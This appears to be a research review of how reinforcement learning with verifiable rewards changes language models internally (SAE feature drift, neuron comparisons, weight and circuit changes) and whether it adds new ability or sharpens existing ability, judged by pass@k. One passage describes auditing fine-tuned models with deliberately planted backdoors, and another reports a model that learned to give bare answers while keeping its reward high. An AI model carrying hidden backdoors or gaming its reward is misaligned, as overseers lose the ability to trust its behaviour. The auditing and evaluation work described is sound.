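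Researchers had largely given up on interpreting individual neurons because many seemed to do several unrelated jobs. In one image model, for example, the same neuron fired for cats' faces and the fronts of cars. An OpenAI project in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Goodfire's Cammarata argued that neurons are easier to interpret with better tools and in newer models. He estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He thinks much of the apparent confusion arises because neurons come to detect additional, related things during training. One that detected "iy", for example, came to detect "diy"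 and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers more controlled evidence. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. A judge model given a short description of a neuron predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. However, the alternatives were random text, which is easier to rule out than passages on similar subjects.

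Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a compatible conclusion in November by examining what neurons add to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases. In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

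Readable neurons do not guarantee a short explanation of the whole model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by the LessWrong user inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

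*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The test cases were mostly models with deliberately planted behaviours, such as backdoors, so they don't show how well the method would work on an ordinary reinforcement learning run. A neuron's meaning can also change as training alters the weights around it, even though its number stays the same. A team can check for this by testing whether the neuron still adds nearly the same vector and fires on the same passages.

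Comparing neurons is therefore a sensible first step, especially for a team without a suitable SAE. The shared SAE is still better documented for a series of checkpoints, because Du and colleagues used one to follow an entire run.

### Fixed-SAE Track on one run

Du and colleagues call their method Fixed-SAE Track. Their main experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on mathematics with GRPO for 600 steps and saved it every 50 steps, which gave 13 checkpoints including the start. A rollout earned the reward only if its answer was correct and appeared inside a required tag or box. They then analysed the run in five steps:

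1. Run prompts through all 13 checkpoints and record the activation at layer 27, of 28, on the last token of each prompt. Pool these activations and put them on a common scale.
2. Train one SAE with 12,288 features on the pool. For each activation, this SAE keeps only the 32 strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Freeze it.
3. Encode every checkpoint with the frozen SAE and average each feature's activation over the prompts. A feature's drift is its average at the last checkpoint minus its average at the first.
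4. Label the features that drifted most by looking at the generated tokens on which they fire strongly.
5. Add the directions of the amplified features to the starting model, or remove features from the trained model, and see what happens to its answers.

If a feature's activations on four prompts are 0, 0, 1 and 0 at the start and 0, 2, 1 and 1 at the end, its average activation rises from 0.25 to 1.00, a drift of +0.75. The researchers also track the share of prompts on which the feature fires, which here rises from 25% to 75%.

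Substantial drift was concentrated in about ten of the 12,288 features, and it was greatest near the output. With a separate SAE for each layer, the largest drift was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.017 at layer 20, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27. About 86% of the amplification happened in the first 50 steps. Du and colleagues describe the drift as gradual, but most of the amplification happened between the first two checkpoints, where the method cannot measure its course. Saving checkpoints every few steps at the beginning would make this phase visible.

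The amplified features mostly respond to layout: paragraph breaks, the start of a new step, and the symbols that open and close a formula. Calling them "formatting" features is a little loose, because the most amplified one responds to arithmetic operators, which are part of the calculation. The suppressed features respond to the people, objects and units in a problem and to connecting text. The researchers also selected features whose averages rose along with the reward, and again found mainly paragraph breaks and section marks. This adds less evidence than it seems to, because with 13 checkpoints, any feature that rises steadily will correlate with a reward that also rises steadily.

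The analysis has other limits. The SAE leaves about 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained at the start of training and 54% at the end, so large changes could lie outside its features. The paper measures drift at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, but labels features using tokens from the model's answers, and a feature may not mean the same thing in both places. The paper also reports drifts as large as 0.81 for single features when it compares runs, far above the 0.060 in its comparison of layers, and does not explain the difference.

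Other runs gave similar but not identical results. Across four reinforcement learning set-ups, the rank correlation between the drifts of all features averaged 0.42. GRPO and an older algorithm, REINFORCE, overlapped more in the features they suppressed (0.61) than in those they amplified (0.28), where overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. A list of amplified features is therefore best treated as specific to one run.

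### Correct answers and answers the grader can find

Du and colleagues graded every response in three ways. Strict accuracy requires a correct answer inside a wrapper (the tag or box), as the reward does. Lenient accuracy doesn't require the wrapper and uses the final number in the response if necessary. The tag rate is the share of responses with a valid wrapper, whether or not the answer is right. In one example, the starting model correctly gets 7 but does not put it in a tag, so its response passes only the lenient test. After training, the model does essentially the same arithmetic and adds the tag.

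They then steered the starting model by adding the amplified features' directions to its activations at layer 27, at several strengths:

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Steered, strength 5 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.317 |
| Steered, strength 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Steered, strength 15 | 0.117 | 0.200 | 0.467 |
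| Steered, strength 20 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| After GRPO | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

Steering at a strength of 10 did about as well as 600 steps of training. Random directions did not produce the same peak, so the result depends on these particular features. The published confidence intervals correspond to 120 test problems, so scores of 0.192 and 0.175 equal 23 and 21 correct answers. The researchers chose the best strength using the same problems on which they report results, which slightly inflates steering's score.

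Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy multiplied by the tag rate, so the gain can be split between the two. The product was 0.275 × 0.092 = 0.025 before training and 0.308 × 0.533 = 0.164 after it. If only the tag rate had changed, the product would have reached 0.275 × 0.533 = 0.147. Nearly nine-tenths of the increase therefore came from the model tagging its answers more often, which let the grader find them.

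The paper's summary states that steering recovers "around 80%" of the performance gain. It doesn't specify the measure, and the figure matches none of the three. By the strict measure, steering added 17 correct answers and training added 15, so steering recovered 113% of the gain. It recovered 115% for the tag rate and 175% for lenient accuracy, where steering added only 7 correct answers and training 4. The table supports the simpler conclusion that steering reproduced the effect of this short training run to within the margin of error.

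The choice of measure can reverse the finding. An earlier version of the experiment used only lenient accuracy and much stronger steering, and the researchers concluded that steering was useless or harmful.

### Features for arithmetic

Some features do seem to matter for the mathematics itself. Du and colleagues looked for features that met four conditions, including being active when the starting model solved a problem it was unlikely to solve and being amplified on four mathematics datasets. When they removed these features from the trained model, lenient accuracy fell from 0.358 to 0.242 on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and from 0.208 to 0.117 on the harder MATH-500. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by no more than 0.008, and removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect. Without the mathematics features, the model still wrote orderly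 solutions but got the numbers wrong. Its scores on general knowledge and logic barely changed, so the features appear to serve arithmetic in particular.

Steering the starting model by adding the same features hardly helped. The best attempt held them at a fixed level and raised accuracy by 0.06, compared with about 0.34 from training. The trained model keeps these features active throughout a solution, whereas in the starting model they fade. Steering could therefore copy the formatting that training taught, but not most of what these features contribute to a calculation. A failed steering experiment is thus poor evidence that a feature is unimportant.

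### Longer training and problems newly solved

After the 600-step run, the model used the required wrapper in only 53% of its answers. The run had levelled off because its learning rate was scheduled to shrink, so Du and colleagues restarted from the plateau and trained for 2,000 more steps at a constant rate. Compared with the starting model, the tag rate rose from 0.108 to 0.983, strict accuracy from 0.050 to 0.408 and lenient accuracy from 0.300 to 0.408. The researchers interpret the lenient gain as a modest improvement in reasoning. If this test also used 120 problems, which would fit the figures, the model solved 13 more than before, a gain of about 1.8 standard errors. Formatting can also affect lenient grading, since a marked answer is easier to extract than the last number in a paragraph.

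Another experiment examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved after training but had previously got wrong when it always chose the most likely token. The researchers sampled 64 attempts at each problem from the model as it was before training. It succeeded on 23.5% of attempts, had a pass@8 of 0.78 (the average chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct), and solved all 29 problems at least once. Training had made the model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find, at least on these fairly easy problems, though researchers dispute how far that holds in general.

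A comparison with prompting suggests that how much reinforcement learning adds beyond teaching the expected format depends on the difficulty of the problems. Showing the untrained model a few worked examples, which demonstrate the format, raised its GSM8K accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost matching the 76.0% that the trained model achieved without examples. On the harder MATH-500 problems, examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, while training raised it to 61.4%.

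Du and colleagues also announce a synthetic benchmark, with features known in advance, to test whether reinforcement learning can create new features, but they report no results from it. Their evidence covers which features grew and shrank, and does not settle whether longer training would create new ones.

### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

A team often has to choose between rewarding a model's own attempts and training it to imitate a stronger model. Shi and colleagues examined the difference inside the model. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B and trained each in both ways on the same mathematics problems. They then tested the results on other subjects as well:

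| Model | MATH-500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 26.0% | 20.1% | 78.5% |
| After SFT | 68.4% | 19.6% | 51.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 77.0% | 50.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 77.6% | 86.9% |
| After SFT | 69.2% | 30.1% | 79.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 71.4% | 76.1% | 90.7% |

SFT taught mathematics but often damaged other abilities, while reinforcement learning preserved or improved most of them. This may be because SFT changed the model's features more. In the crosscoders, most features were shared about equally with the starting model after either kind of training, but SFT also produced many features with a specificity above 0.8 and left some of the starting model's features almost unused. Reinforcement learning produced few features at either extreme. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained one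 crosscoder on all three models together and when they ran a test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Part of this contrast may come from the source of the training text. SFT trained the model on a teacher's reasoning, while reinforcement learning trained it on its own. A model probably needs new features to imitate another model's style. The experiment therefore doesn't show what SFT on the model's own correct answers would do.

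Shi and colleagues also looked for the features that make the benefit spread beyond mathematics. For each of five non-mathematical tasks, they took the questions that the starting model got wrong and the trained model got right, and kept the features that were much more active in the trained model. Fifty features met this criterion on all five tasks in Qwen3-4B, and 16 did in Qwen2.5-7B. Setting these features to zero in the trained Qwen3-4B made it fail between 14% and 46% of the questions. Setting them to a high value in the two starting models let them solve between 12.5% and 56%.

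These interventions are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers chose test questions that the starting model had failed and the trained model had answered correctly, so any disturbance could only lower the trained model's score or raise the starting model's. Guessing would get 25% right on four-option questions, which could explain several of the smaller gains but not the largest. The researchers report no comparison with randomly chosen features in the main text. They did find effects in the same direction on two tasks that they had not used to select the features.

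The 50 features may also relate to question format. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, about what guessing gives on questions with five options. A model can score that low because it lacks common sense or because it doesn't handle the question format, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the starting model already had the necessary knowledge. They do not describe what text the features respond to. Labelling the features by token, as Du and colleagues did, would help determine whether they relate to format.

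Shi and colleagues also report a difference in timing between SFT and reinforcement learning. They compared five checkpoints per run by listing the 50 most specific features at each. The lists for SFT stayed much the same from early on, while those for reinforcement learning hardly overlapped until near the end. They conclude that reinforcement learning keeps reorganising the model's features. However, each list came from a separately trained crosscoder, and the main text does not explain how the researchers matched features between them. Reinforcement learning also produces few highly specific features, so many of its top 50 are probably close to tied, and small errors would reshuffle them. Du and colleagues found that most amplification happens in the first 50 steps, which is evidence against continued reorganisation.

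### Changes in the weights

Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, made a similar comparison without using features. They trained OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on school mathematics, once with GRPO and once with SFT on answers from DeepSeek's R1, and saved 20 checkpoints of each run. For each checkpoint, they measured the KL divergence between its predictions and the starting model's, and how much each weight matrix had changed. The divergence rose steeply and then levelled off under SFT, but rose slowly and stayed much lower under GRPO.

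The weights changed roughly 40 to 50 times as much under SFT as under GRPO. This is weak evidence about the methods themselves, because the researchers had to use a learning rate about fifty times higher for SFT (about 0.00005) than for GRPO (0.000001). GRPO failed to train well at higher rates, so a team would see the same difference in practice, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the reward from that of smaller steps, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

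GRPO and SFT both made the model better at math but worse at following instructions. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 35% to 40% after GRPO and to 42% after three passes of SFT. Accuracy on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 68% to 47% after GRPO and to 33% after SFT. A model can apparently lose a good part of an ability that the reward did not measure, even when training changes little inside it.

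The largest changes under GRPO were in the query and key weights of the middle layers. These weights determine which earlier tokens the model draws on when it processes a token, while the value and output weights determine what information it takes from them. Rajani and colleagues suggest that GRPO changes which tokens the model attends to without changing what information it takes from them. This is compatible with the late-layer drift that Du and colleagues found, because the effects of middle-layer weight changes carry forward through the residual stream and can produce the largest activation differences in later layers.

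Rajani and colleagues then tried to use their findings to improve training. Because the query and key weights had changed most, they ran SFT on only those weights. Accuracy on MATH-500 came to 34%, slightly below the starting model, so the weights that training changes most are evidently not a reliable guide to which weights need training. They also froze the middle-layer MLPs, which earlier research had linked to factual memory, to try to protect the model's knowledge. This kept the gain on MATH-500 and raised accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 25% to 36%, but other knowledge scores stayed level or fell. They call the results inconclusive.

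### Changes in the circuits

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, studied the connections between a model's parts. Each attention block or MLP receives the sum of what earlier parts have added to the residual stream. The researchers treat every such contribution as an edge in a network and ask how much the model's loss would change without it. Removing edges one at a time would take far too long, so they use an approximation:

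change in loss ≈ −(gradient of the loss at the receiving part · contribution of the edge)

If the edge's contribution is (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.1, 0.3), their dot product is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so removing the edge should raise the loss by about 0.1. One forward pass and one backward pass give this estimate for every edge.

The researchers applied the method to four pairs of published models with about 7 billion parameters, comparing the model before and after further training in each pair. In the three pairs where this training used GRPO or PPO, edges usually became stronger on average and more varied in strength. For a Mistral model on the longest excerpts from the MATH dataset, average strength rose by 13%, from 0.000358 to 0.000405, and a measure of how far a few extreme edges dominate fell from 285 to 220. The exceptions occurred mostly when the researchers analysed only the first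 few tokens of an answer.

The fourth pair, trained with DPO, showed no consistent increase in strength. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to sampling, because GRPO and PPO train on new attempts that vary widely, whereas DPO uses a largely fixed set of pairs. They report that changing the sampling temperature had effects consistent with this. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single DPO pair with its own starting model and training data. Edge strength also depends on the gradient of the loss, so a change in the model's confidence could alter it even if the model still relied on the same connections.

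The study covers only problems that both models in a pair solved, so it shows how training changes the way the model processes problems it could already solve. The feature search by Shi and colleagues instead covers only questions that the model answered incorrectly before training and correctly afterward.

### Common ground and open questions

The studies agree that reinforcement learning builds mostly on what the model already has. Du and colleagues found large drift in only a few features, Shi and colleagues found few features exclusive to the trained model, and Rajani and colleagues found that the model's predictions stayed closer to the original model's than they did after SFT. Zhang and colleagues report that connections strengthened broadly, which is compatible with the other findings because the connections already existed and the average increases were modest.

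These studies agree less on what the change is for. Du and colleagues report mainly formatting changes in a short run, Shi and colleagues report general features that help with many tasks, and Zhang and colleagues report more varied use of the network. The models, prompts and measures all differ, so these findings could all be correct. The formatting result probably depends most on circumstances, because the model in that run began by using the required wrapper in 9% of its answers and could easily gain a lot of reward by learning to use it. A model that already follows the format would have to gain reward in some other way.

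All the models in these studies had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the training was largely on mathematics. Du and colleagues found similar amplified features in models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, but their attempts to confirm causes by removing features from those models were inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues ran out of memory with models above 7 billion parameters. Beam is more than 60 times as large as the largest model studied. We can't assume that ten features would capture what a model learns from hundreds of commands in a software project, where it has to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes.

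Comparing activations on a fixed set of prompts can also miss changes that are obvious from reading a few training rollouts. In one heavily trained run, Du and colleagues found that the average response to training prompts had shrunk from 205 tokens to 9. The model had learned to give only the answer, without any working, and its reward stayed high. On new problems, though, it still wrote solutions of normal length, and its arithmetic features looked stable.

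## Telling new ability from more reliable use of existing ability

A rising score can mean that a model has gained new ability or that it uses existing ability more reliably. Users benefit either way, because they usually see only one answer, but the difference affects how a team should improve the model further. If training only makes existing solutions more likely, a team may get most of the gain from a short run, a better prompt or a fix to the answer format. If training builds new ability, longer runs and new problems may keep improving the model. Researchers have disputed since 2025 which of these RLVR does, and much of the dispute is about how to interpret pass@k.

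### Estimating pass@k

Drawing exactly k attempts at a problem gives a noisy estimate, because the result is either a success or a failure. Researchers instead draw a larger number of attempts, n, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include at least one correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to pick only wrong ones. For 4 correct answers in 64 attempts and k = 8:

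1 − C(60, 8)/C(64, 8) = 1 − (56 × 55 × 54 × 53)/(64 × 63 × 62 × 61) = 1 − 0.578 ≈ 0.42

The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives 0.40 here and underestimates pass@k on average. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

If every attempt fails, the estimate is zero for every k, even though the model's true success rate may be higher. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%. So "unsolvable" in this debate always means unsolved within some number of attempts.

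### What it means when two curves cross

Suppose a starting model solves each of 100 problems on 10% of its attempts. After training, it solves each of 60 problems on half of its attempts and never solves the other 40.

| Attempts (k) | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 8 | 57% | 60% |
| 9 | 61% | 60% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 60% |

The curves cross between eight and nine attempts. Training has made the model more reliable on some problems but unable to solve others that it could solve before. The curves can cross even when training has also taught the model to solve new problems. For example, if the starting model could never have solved ten of those 60 problems, its curve would level off at 90% and still cross the trained model's curve. To find such gains, a team has to compare the models problem by problem.

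### Evidence that RLVR sharpens existing ability

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared starting models with their RLVR-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the starting models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. Of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved.

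They also followed a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The last 300 steps raised pass@1 by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 points on new ones, and pass@256 fell by 4.4 points. The training reward rose steadily, so a team watching only that would have missed the small gain on new problems and the drop in pass@256.

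Yue and colleagues conclude that the starting model limits what RLVR can achieve. By contrast, SFT on a stronger model's reasoning raised the whole pass@k curve. Their evidence is weaker for the claim that every reasoning path of the trained model already exists in the starting model. That claim rests partly on a check of two AIME problems, in which the starting model assigned high probability to the trained model's responses. In a published sample of programming problems, the trained model also solved one that the starting model did not.

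In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained their own models from scratch, with 150 million or 1 billion parameters, so they could trace what reinforcement learning amplifies. The pre-training data included three sets of worked mathematics problems with recognisable formats, two solved in code and one in ordinary language. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on school mathematics. Within the first pass over the problems, a model would settle on one format and nearly abandon the others, and pass@1 rose most during this switch. For one model, pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end.

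Training usually moved the model to the format in which it was most accurate, even if that format was not the most common. One model wrote 62% of its solutions in one code format and 28% in another, and training moved it to the second, in which it was more accurate. But when the researchers doubled the amount of the more common format in pre-training, the model settled on that format and its accuracy fell. Before a long run, a team can check whether one format is more accurate by sorting a sample of rollouts by format and comparing their accuracy. If one is clearly better, asking for it in the prompt may achieve part of the gain from training.

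Not all of the improvement came from switching formats. Models that had seen only one of the three sets still improved, and training on easier problems also helped on harder ones. These models were very small by current standards, and the preferred format differed between the two sizes, so the format preferences may not carry over to larger models.

### Random rewards and memorised answers

Some models improve even when the reward has nothing to do with their answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards and 29.1 from rewards for correct answers, a difference of only 7.7 points. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025.

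Clipping, which limits each GRPO update, may contribute. If the limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times a token's previous probability, a token at 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%, but a token at 90% can never reach it because its limit would be 108%. Clipping could therefore favour what the model already tends to write, such as the code-like reasoning of Qwen2.5-Math. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is.

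Memorisation is another explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5 saw common test problems during pre-training. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with random or wrong rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* calls the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts and clipping settings.

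Contamination also distorts pass@k. A starting model that has memorised an answer will probably produce it in 256 attempts, which makes its range look wider and training look less useful. Results on old benchmarks are therefore weaker evidence that training sharpens existing ability rather than adding new ability, although Yue and colleagues saw the same crossing on programming problems published between August 2024 and January 2025.

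The evidence also comes largely from Qwen models. Yue and colleagues included one Llama model, and Zhao and colleagues trained their own models, but most of the other experiments on released models, on both sides of the dispute, started from Qwen or a model derived from it.

Random rewards are a useful control. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes using them to measure how much performance a model can reach without any feedback on correctness. Comparing a short run with random rewards to an equally short run with true rewards shows how much of the early gain depends on the verifier.

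### Lucky guesses at large k

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would score 64% on pass@1,024, so a high score at large k can include many lucky guesses. The starting model probably benefits more from guessing, because *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that some trained models produce fewer different final answers.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR-trained version. It counted a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, using an 8-billion-parameter model to judge each solution several times. On ordinary pass@k the starting model caught up, but under the stricter measure the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The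 models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and not at all on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

Rewarding only final answers can still improve reasoning. Suppose that 20% of rollouts reason correctly, and that correct reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time. The mean reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and the standard deviation is 0.439. Rollouts with correct reasoning then get an average advantage of (0.90 − 0.26)/0.439 = +1.46, and the others get (0.10 − 0.26)/0.439 = −0.36. The policy shifts towards correct reasoning even though the verifier never checks it. This works only if the model already reasons correctly in some rollouts, so the argument is compatible with sharpening, in which training makes the model use an existing ability more reliably.

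Guessing probably explains part of the crossing on AIME, but not the crossing in general. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of its 25. The curves also crossed in programming, where a lucky guess rarely passes a full set of tests.

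A right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, even after training. In the run that Wen and colleagues reproduced, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly after 180 training steps, but a substantial share of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested smaller Qwen and Llama models on a wider range of tasks. On a geometry task, training made the reasoning steps easier to check and more important to the answer, but as the title indicates, a team cannot rely on this happening on other tasks.

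### Longer training

*ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) suggests that earlier training runs were too short and too narrowly focused on one subject for a model to discover anything new. It reports that prolonged training widened the range of problems its model could solve, but acknowledges some loss in pass@k.

Later tests of their models are less encouraging. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) collects competition problems that open starting models are unlikely to solve even in 1,024 attempts. Liu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model and other RLVR-trained models did not substantially extend the range of its problems that could be solved. Wu and colleagues, who include several of the *ProRL* researchers, found that more questions lost a verified solution after RLVR than gained one. Neither test rules out gains on other kinds of task, which matter because the original argument was about training on varied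 tasks.

A net loss of solvable problems can also hide real gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 mathematics problems. Some test problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Updating only on problems with no success in eight rollouts raised pass@256 on harder benchmarks above the starting model's.

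Some of these gains could be due to chance. A model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 attempts without any training. A team should therefore resample both the problems that appear newly solved and those that appear lost.

Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the same problems, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. This is strong evidence against repeating the same problems for so long, but weaker evidence about the training Liu and colleagues propose, which uses many more steps on varied tasks.

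### Larger models and limits on length

Most reasoning models work under a token limit, and an unfinished response scores zero. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released RLVR models with their starting models, which were already trained to reason at length. Eighteen pairs had up to 7 billion parameters, and the other two had 14 and 32 billion. Yang split each gain in pass@1 into the parts that came from finishing within the limit, from being right once finished, and from solving problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong in all eight attempts.

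Suppose that the starting model finishes 60% of its responses and is right on 80% of those, for a score of 48%. After training, it finishes 90% and is right on 82%, for a score of 73.8%. Leaving newly solved problems aside, the split is:

finishing: (0.90 − 0.60) × 0.82 = 24.6 points
reliability: 0.60 × (0.82 − 0.80) = 1.2 points

Nearly all of this gain comes from finishing within the token limit, and the starting model might match it with a higher limit. In Yang's data, finishing accounted for 82% of the change at limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Where the starting model already had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain came from greater reliability.

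Newly solved problems, minus those the trained model could no longer solve, added at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. A problem counted as unsolved after only eight failed attempts, so this figure should overstate the gain from RLVR. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only 3.5% still counted as newly solved after resampling or reading the responses. One of the models was a later version of *ProRL*, whose entire gain on physics at its training limit came from finishing more of its responses.

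Yang recommends comparing models with a token limit at least as high as the one used in training. At a lower limit, the comparison partly measures the length of each model's responses. The study extends the evidence to models with 32 billion parameters, but Beam is about 16 times larger.

### Agents and combinations of skills

An agent's result also depends on how many actions it may take. To find the nationality of a film's director, it has to look up the director and then search for that person, so extra attempts with one search each won't help much. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore varied both the number of attempts and the number of rounds of search. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, once with GRPO and once with SFT on expert examples. The table shows how many of 100 problems each model solved at least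 once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of search for the two types of search question:

| Task | Starting model | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, GRPO gained five problems and lost one relative to the starting model. Its lead grew with the number of attempts, whereas in mathematics the lead usually shrinks. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught the agent something new. The result is suggestive, but a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. The evidence for a difference between GRPO and SFT is stronger, since GRPO solved nine problems that SFT did not, and SFT solved only one that GRPO did not.

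Making each step more reliable can also let a model solve problems it almost never solved before. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds 12% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this effect to explain how practice on solvable problems lets a model solve problems it previously could not.

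Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically teach a model to combine skills it already has. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested three small models on invented tasks and found that some could perform every component skill reliably but still did not learn to combine them, because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. A modest amount of training on combinations fixed this. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar result. After SFT on two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts, but without that step it brought no improvement. Yuan and colleagues had earlier found that reinforcement learning could teach combinations without such examples, so the requirement may depend on the task or on how often the model succeeds by chance.

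*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used synthetic problems to control what the model had already seen. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the training problems were slightly harder than those in pre-training, but gave no gain when they were familiar or much too hard. This helps reconcile the two sides, since training on familiar mathematics would mostly make existing ability more reliable, while training on problems just beyond the model's range could add new ability.

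### Deciding whether to stop, continue or change the data

A team can combine these measurements into a procedure. The steps come from separate studies, and none of those studies tests the whole sequence.

1. Set aside test problems before training. Use problems newer than the model, or generate new ones, and set the token limit at or above the one used in training.
2. Grade correctness and format separately, and record whether each response finished. If the gain is mostly format or finishing, give the starting model worked examples or a higher limit and see how much of the gap closes.
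3. Measure pass@1 and pass@256 on the starting model and on several checkpoints. Count the problems gained and lost, resample them, and read some of the solutions. With 500 problems, this takes 128,000 rollouts per checkpoint, or about 0.13% of the number in Beam's run. For long software tasks, a smaller k may have to do.
4. Run fixed prompts through the checkpoints and see whether the features or neurons that changed most have levelled off. Include features linked to the task itself, because in Du and colleagues' work the formatting changes came early and longer training still added some accuracy. Check the learning rate too, since a rate close to zero will flatten every curve.
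5. Compare the results with this table:

| Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems | Internal change | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
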